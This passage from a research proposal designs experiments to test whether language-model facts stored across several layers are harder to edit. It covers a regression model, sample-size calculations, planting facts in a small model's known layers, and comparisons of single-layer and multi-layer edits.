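The neighborhood score, which measures damage to other facts, should include only facts the model knew before the edit. *KLOD* (2026) separates unwanted changes in which the edit's new answer appears from all others. If an edit places another landmark in Rome and the model then places the Louvre there too, the likely cause is overlap with the edited fact. If the model places the Louvre in Berlin instead, the edit has probably disrupted the model more generally.

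Researchers should measure probabilities as well as accuracy. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, repeated edits left accuracy intact but made the model's confidence a worse guide to which of its answers were right. Researchers could also measure how far a single edit shifts the model's internal vectors on other inputs, as *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) does for 100,000 of them.

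### Separating spread from other causes

For each outcome, a regression would estimate how much spread matters once the other explanations are accounted for:

$$D = \beta_1 S_{\text{dup}} + \beta_2 S_{\text{split}} + \beta_3 N + \beta_4 F + \beta_5 V + \beta_6 O + u_{\text{relation}} + w_{\text{subject}} + \varepsilon.$$

- $D$ is difficulty, scored so that higher always means harder.
- $S_{\text{dup}}$ and $S_{\text{split}}$ are the two kinds of spread, measured by the number of separate paths and the length of the shortest one.
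- $N$ is the new answer's perplexingness, which still varies a little after matching.
- $F$ is familiarity, measured by the old answer's average log-probability and by how often the training data mentions the subject and old answer together.
- $V$ is popularity, measured by the subject's page views.
- $O$ is the typical size of the fact's overlap ratios with other known facts at the edit layer.
- $u$ and $w$ allow for relations and subjects that are harder to edit in general, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains unexplained.

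Researchers should rescale all the measured variables to a standard deviation of 1 so that their coefficients are comparable. The coefficient $\beta_1$ matters most because the difficulty claim mainly concerns duplicated storage. Spread may partly explain why familiar or popular facts are hard or easy to edit, so researchers should report $\beta_1$ with and without controls for familiarity and popularity.

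The study needs a separate control for overlap between facts, because overlap can account for almost all failures. *EngramEdit* (2026) made 5,000 CounterFact edits in a model that looks up short word sequences in a separate memory. The 433 edited facts that shared a memory entry with another edited fact accounted for 48 of the 49 failures, a failure rate of 11%, compared with 0.02% for the rest. Making each edit in a fresh copy of the model avoids these conflicts between edits, but it doesn't remove overlap with facts already stored.

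The most informative comparisons are between facts about the same subject. The Eiffel Tower's location and its architect share a Wikipedia page and, when the subject comes first in the prompt, nearly the same key. If the location has four separate paths and the architect has one, popularity and overlap can't explain a difference in how hard the two facts are to edit. CounterFact has too few facts per subject for these comparisons, but Duan and colleagues' dataset has enough.

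The regression should predict difficulty better with spread than without it, both for left-out facts from the relations used in the fitting and for relations left out entirely. Suppose researchers leave out 20 relations and estimate the effect of spread in each. If spread had no real effect, about 10 of the estimates would have the predicted sign by chance, and the probability of 15 or more having it would be about 2%.

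### How many facts the study needs

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a correlation $r$, this requires about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.80}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

facts. Measurement error raises the number. If the measure of spread has a reliability of 0.5 and the measure of difficulty 0.8, a true correlation of 0.4 appears as $0.4\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8}$, or about 0.25.

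| True correlation | Facts needed with perfect measures | Facts needed with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 47 | 121 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 489 |
| 0.1 | 783 | 1,960 |
| 0.05 | 3,138 | 7,847 |

The controls further increase the number of facts needed, because they remove real differences in spread but not the measurement error. If they account for half of the real differences, the reliability of the remaining variation falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Detecting a true correlation of 0.1 then takes about 2,940 facts.

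A study of 3,000 facts would therefore be large enough. Finding that many should also be possible, because GPT-J correctly completed about a third of the CounterFact facts that Hase and colleagues tried, which implies about 7,100 in the whole dataset. Fewer would qualify if the model had to complete each fact correctly under five wordings, but newer models should complete more facts correctly. If the estimated effect were zero, a study of this size would rule out true correlations above about 0.07.

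A correlation of 0.1 between spread and editing difficulty would account for only 1% of the variation in difficulty. It would matter for understanding how models work, but it would barely help an editor predict which facts will be hard to change.

Comparing the 74 concentrated facts in the study by Hase and colleagues with the other 578 would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.35 standard deviations. That is about 0.025 on their rewrite score, more than twice the largest advantage the 74 facts could have had, so any advantage was too small to detect reliably. Dividing facts into two groups also wastes information. If spread follows a bell curve, a gap of 0.35 standard deviations between those groups requires an underlying correlation of about 0.18. An analysis of the same 652 facts that used each fact's measured spread could detect a correlation as small as 0.11.

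### Planting facts in known layers

A null result would mean little if the measures of spread didn't work. Researchers need to test these measures on facts whose location they already know. Comparing them with another method of locating facts isn't enough because, as Boglioni and colleagues point out, agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right.

A 12-layer model trained on ordinary text and 400 invented facts would be enough for this study. During training, a mask would limit the updates from each fact to a chosen group of MLP neurons, either in one layer or spread across nine. Each fact should appear in several wordings, to avoid the recall failures described above. Researchers could then check whether each measure of spread is higher for the nine-layer facts than for the one-layer facts.

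The models with an addressable memory in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* offer a second check on the measure of spread. In these models, one expert dominates recall of each fact, so a good measure should show one main location per fact, though other weights may also carry some of the information.

Planting facts also allows a test of cause and effect. Researchers would randomly assign half of the facts to one layer and the other half to nine layers, then train a second copy of the model with the assignments reversed. Every fact would be stored narrowly in one copy and widely in the other, with the same content, frequency and new answer. About 200 facts would be enough to detect an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the copies, so 400 leaves a margin.

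The two kinds of storage need different training. For split storage, researchers train all nine groups of neurons on the fact together, then confirm that removing any one group makes the model lose the answer. For duplicated storage, they switch off all but one group at a time during training, so that each group learns to supply the answer alone.

Nine full copies of a fact take up more room than one. If the total number of neurons stays the same, each group becomes more crowded, so overlap rises along with duplication. If each group keeps its full size, the duplicated facts use nine times as many weights. Researchers should run both versions because neither can separate all the causes by itself.

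### Editing one layer or several

If widely stored facts resist editing because the unedited layers still supply the old answer, editing several layers should help those facts most. To test this, researchers could edit every fact twice with MEMIT, once at one layer and once across five, and stop both edits when the probability of the new answer reaches 0.9. Comparing ROME with MEMIT would be harder to interpret, because the methods also differ in how strictly they enforce the new value.

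Whether the old answer returns after an edit may be the most revealing outcome. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* found that edits to one layer were usually easier to reverse than edits to several, probably because multi-layer edits distribute the new information. But its method reverses an edit by changing the weights, so it doesn't show whether a new prompt would bring the old answer back.

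The five updates should be judged together because their effects aren't additive. In the study of sequential editing, leaving out any one of them removed only about half the damage.

This comparison needs more facts than the main one because it depends on the difference between two noisy scores. If each score has a reliability of 0.8 and the two correlate at 0.6, their difference has a reliability of only

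$$\frac{0.8-0.6}{1-0.6} = 0.5.$$

If the measure of spread also has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.1 would appear as 0.05, and detecting it would take about 3,140 facts, even before adding controls.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for false new answers when "spread" means duplicated storage. If storage is split instead, the difficulty claim predicts that more widely spread facts are easier to dislodge, so $\beta_2$ could be negative.

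| | Spread makes editing hard | Edits override the old answer | Content and familiarity matter | Overlap matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on spread, with controls | Positive | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Smallest change needed | Larger for widely stored facts | Unrelated to spread | Larger for improbable new answers | Larger weight change, but not output change |
| Rewordings | Worse for widely stored facts | Unrelated to spread | Worse for familiar facts | Little effect |
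| Return of the old answer | More often for widely stored facts | Possible at any spread | More often for familiar facts | Little effect |
| Related facts | More answers based on the old fact | Old answers survive at any spread | Familiar related facts resist change | Facts with similar keys change most |
| Damage elsewhere | Only through larger edits | Unrelated to spread | Greater for improbable new answers | Rises with the overlap ratio |
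| Gain from editing several layers | Largest for widely stored facts | Unrelated to spread | Unrelated to spread | Depends on overlap in the added layers |

Three of the four explanations predict a coefficient of zero on spread, so distinguishing them requires the other variables. If content or overlap makes editing hard, spread may seem to matter until the regression includes that cause. If edits override the old answer, spread should make no difference even without controls, unless it correlates with something else that makes editing hard. More than one explanation may be partly right. For example, overlap could cause most of the damage while duplicated storage brings back old answers.

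Some results would count clearly against each explanation:

- **Spread:** Duplicated facts need no larger changes, carry over to rewordings just as well, and return no more often, even though the measures of spread correctly identified the planted facts.
- **Override:** Duplicated facts need larger output changes or do worse on rewordings, and this holds for relations left out of the fitting. It would also count against this explanation if the old answer had no advantage over other answers when an edit failed, since the old fact should still be in the weights.
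- **Content and familiarity:** The coefficient on spread stays the same when the regression includes the new answer's probability and the fact's familiarity. A difference between the two copies of the planted model would be stronger evidence, because the facts have the same content in both.
- **Overlap:** Damage to neighbouring facts doesn't rise with the overlap ratio at the edit layer, or facts with nearly identical keys differ as much in the damage they cause as facts with very different keys, after allowing for the size of the edit.
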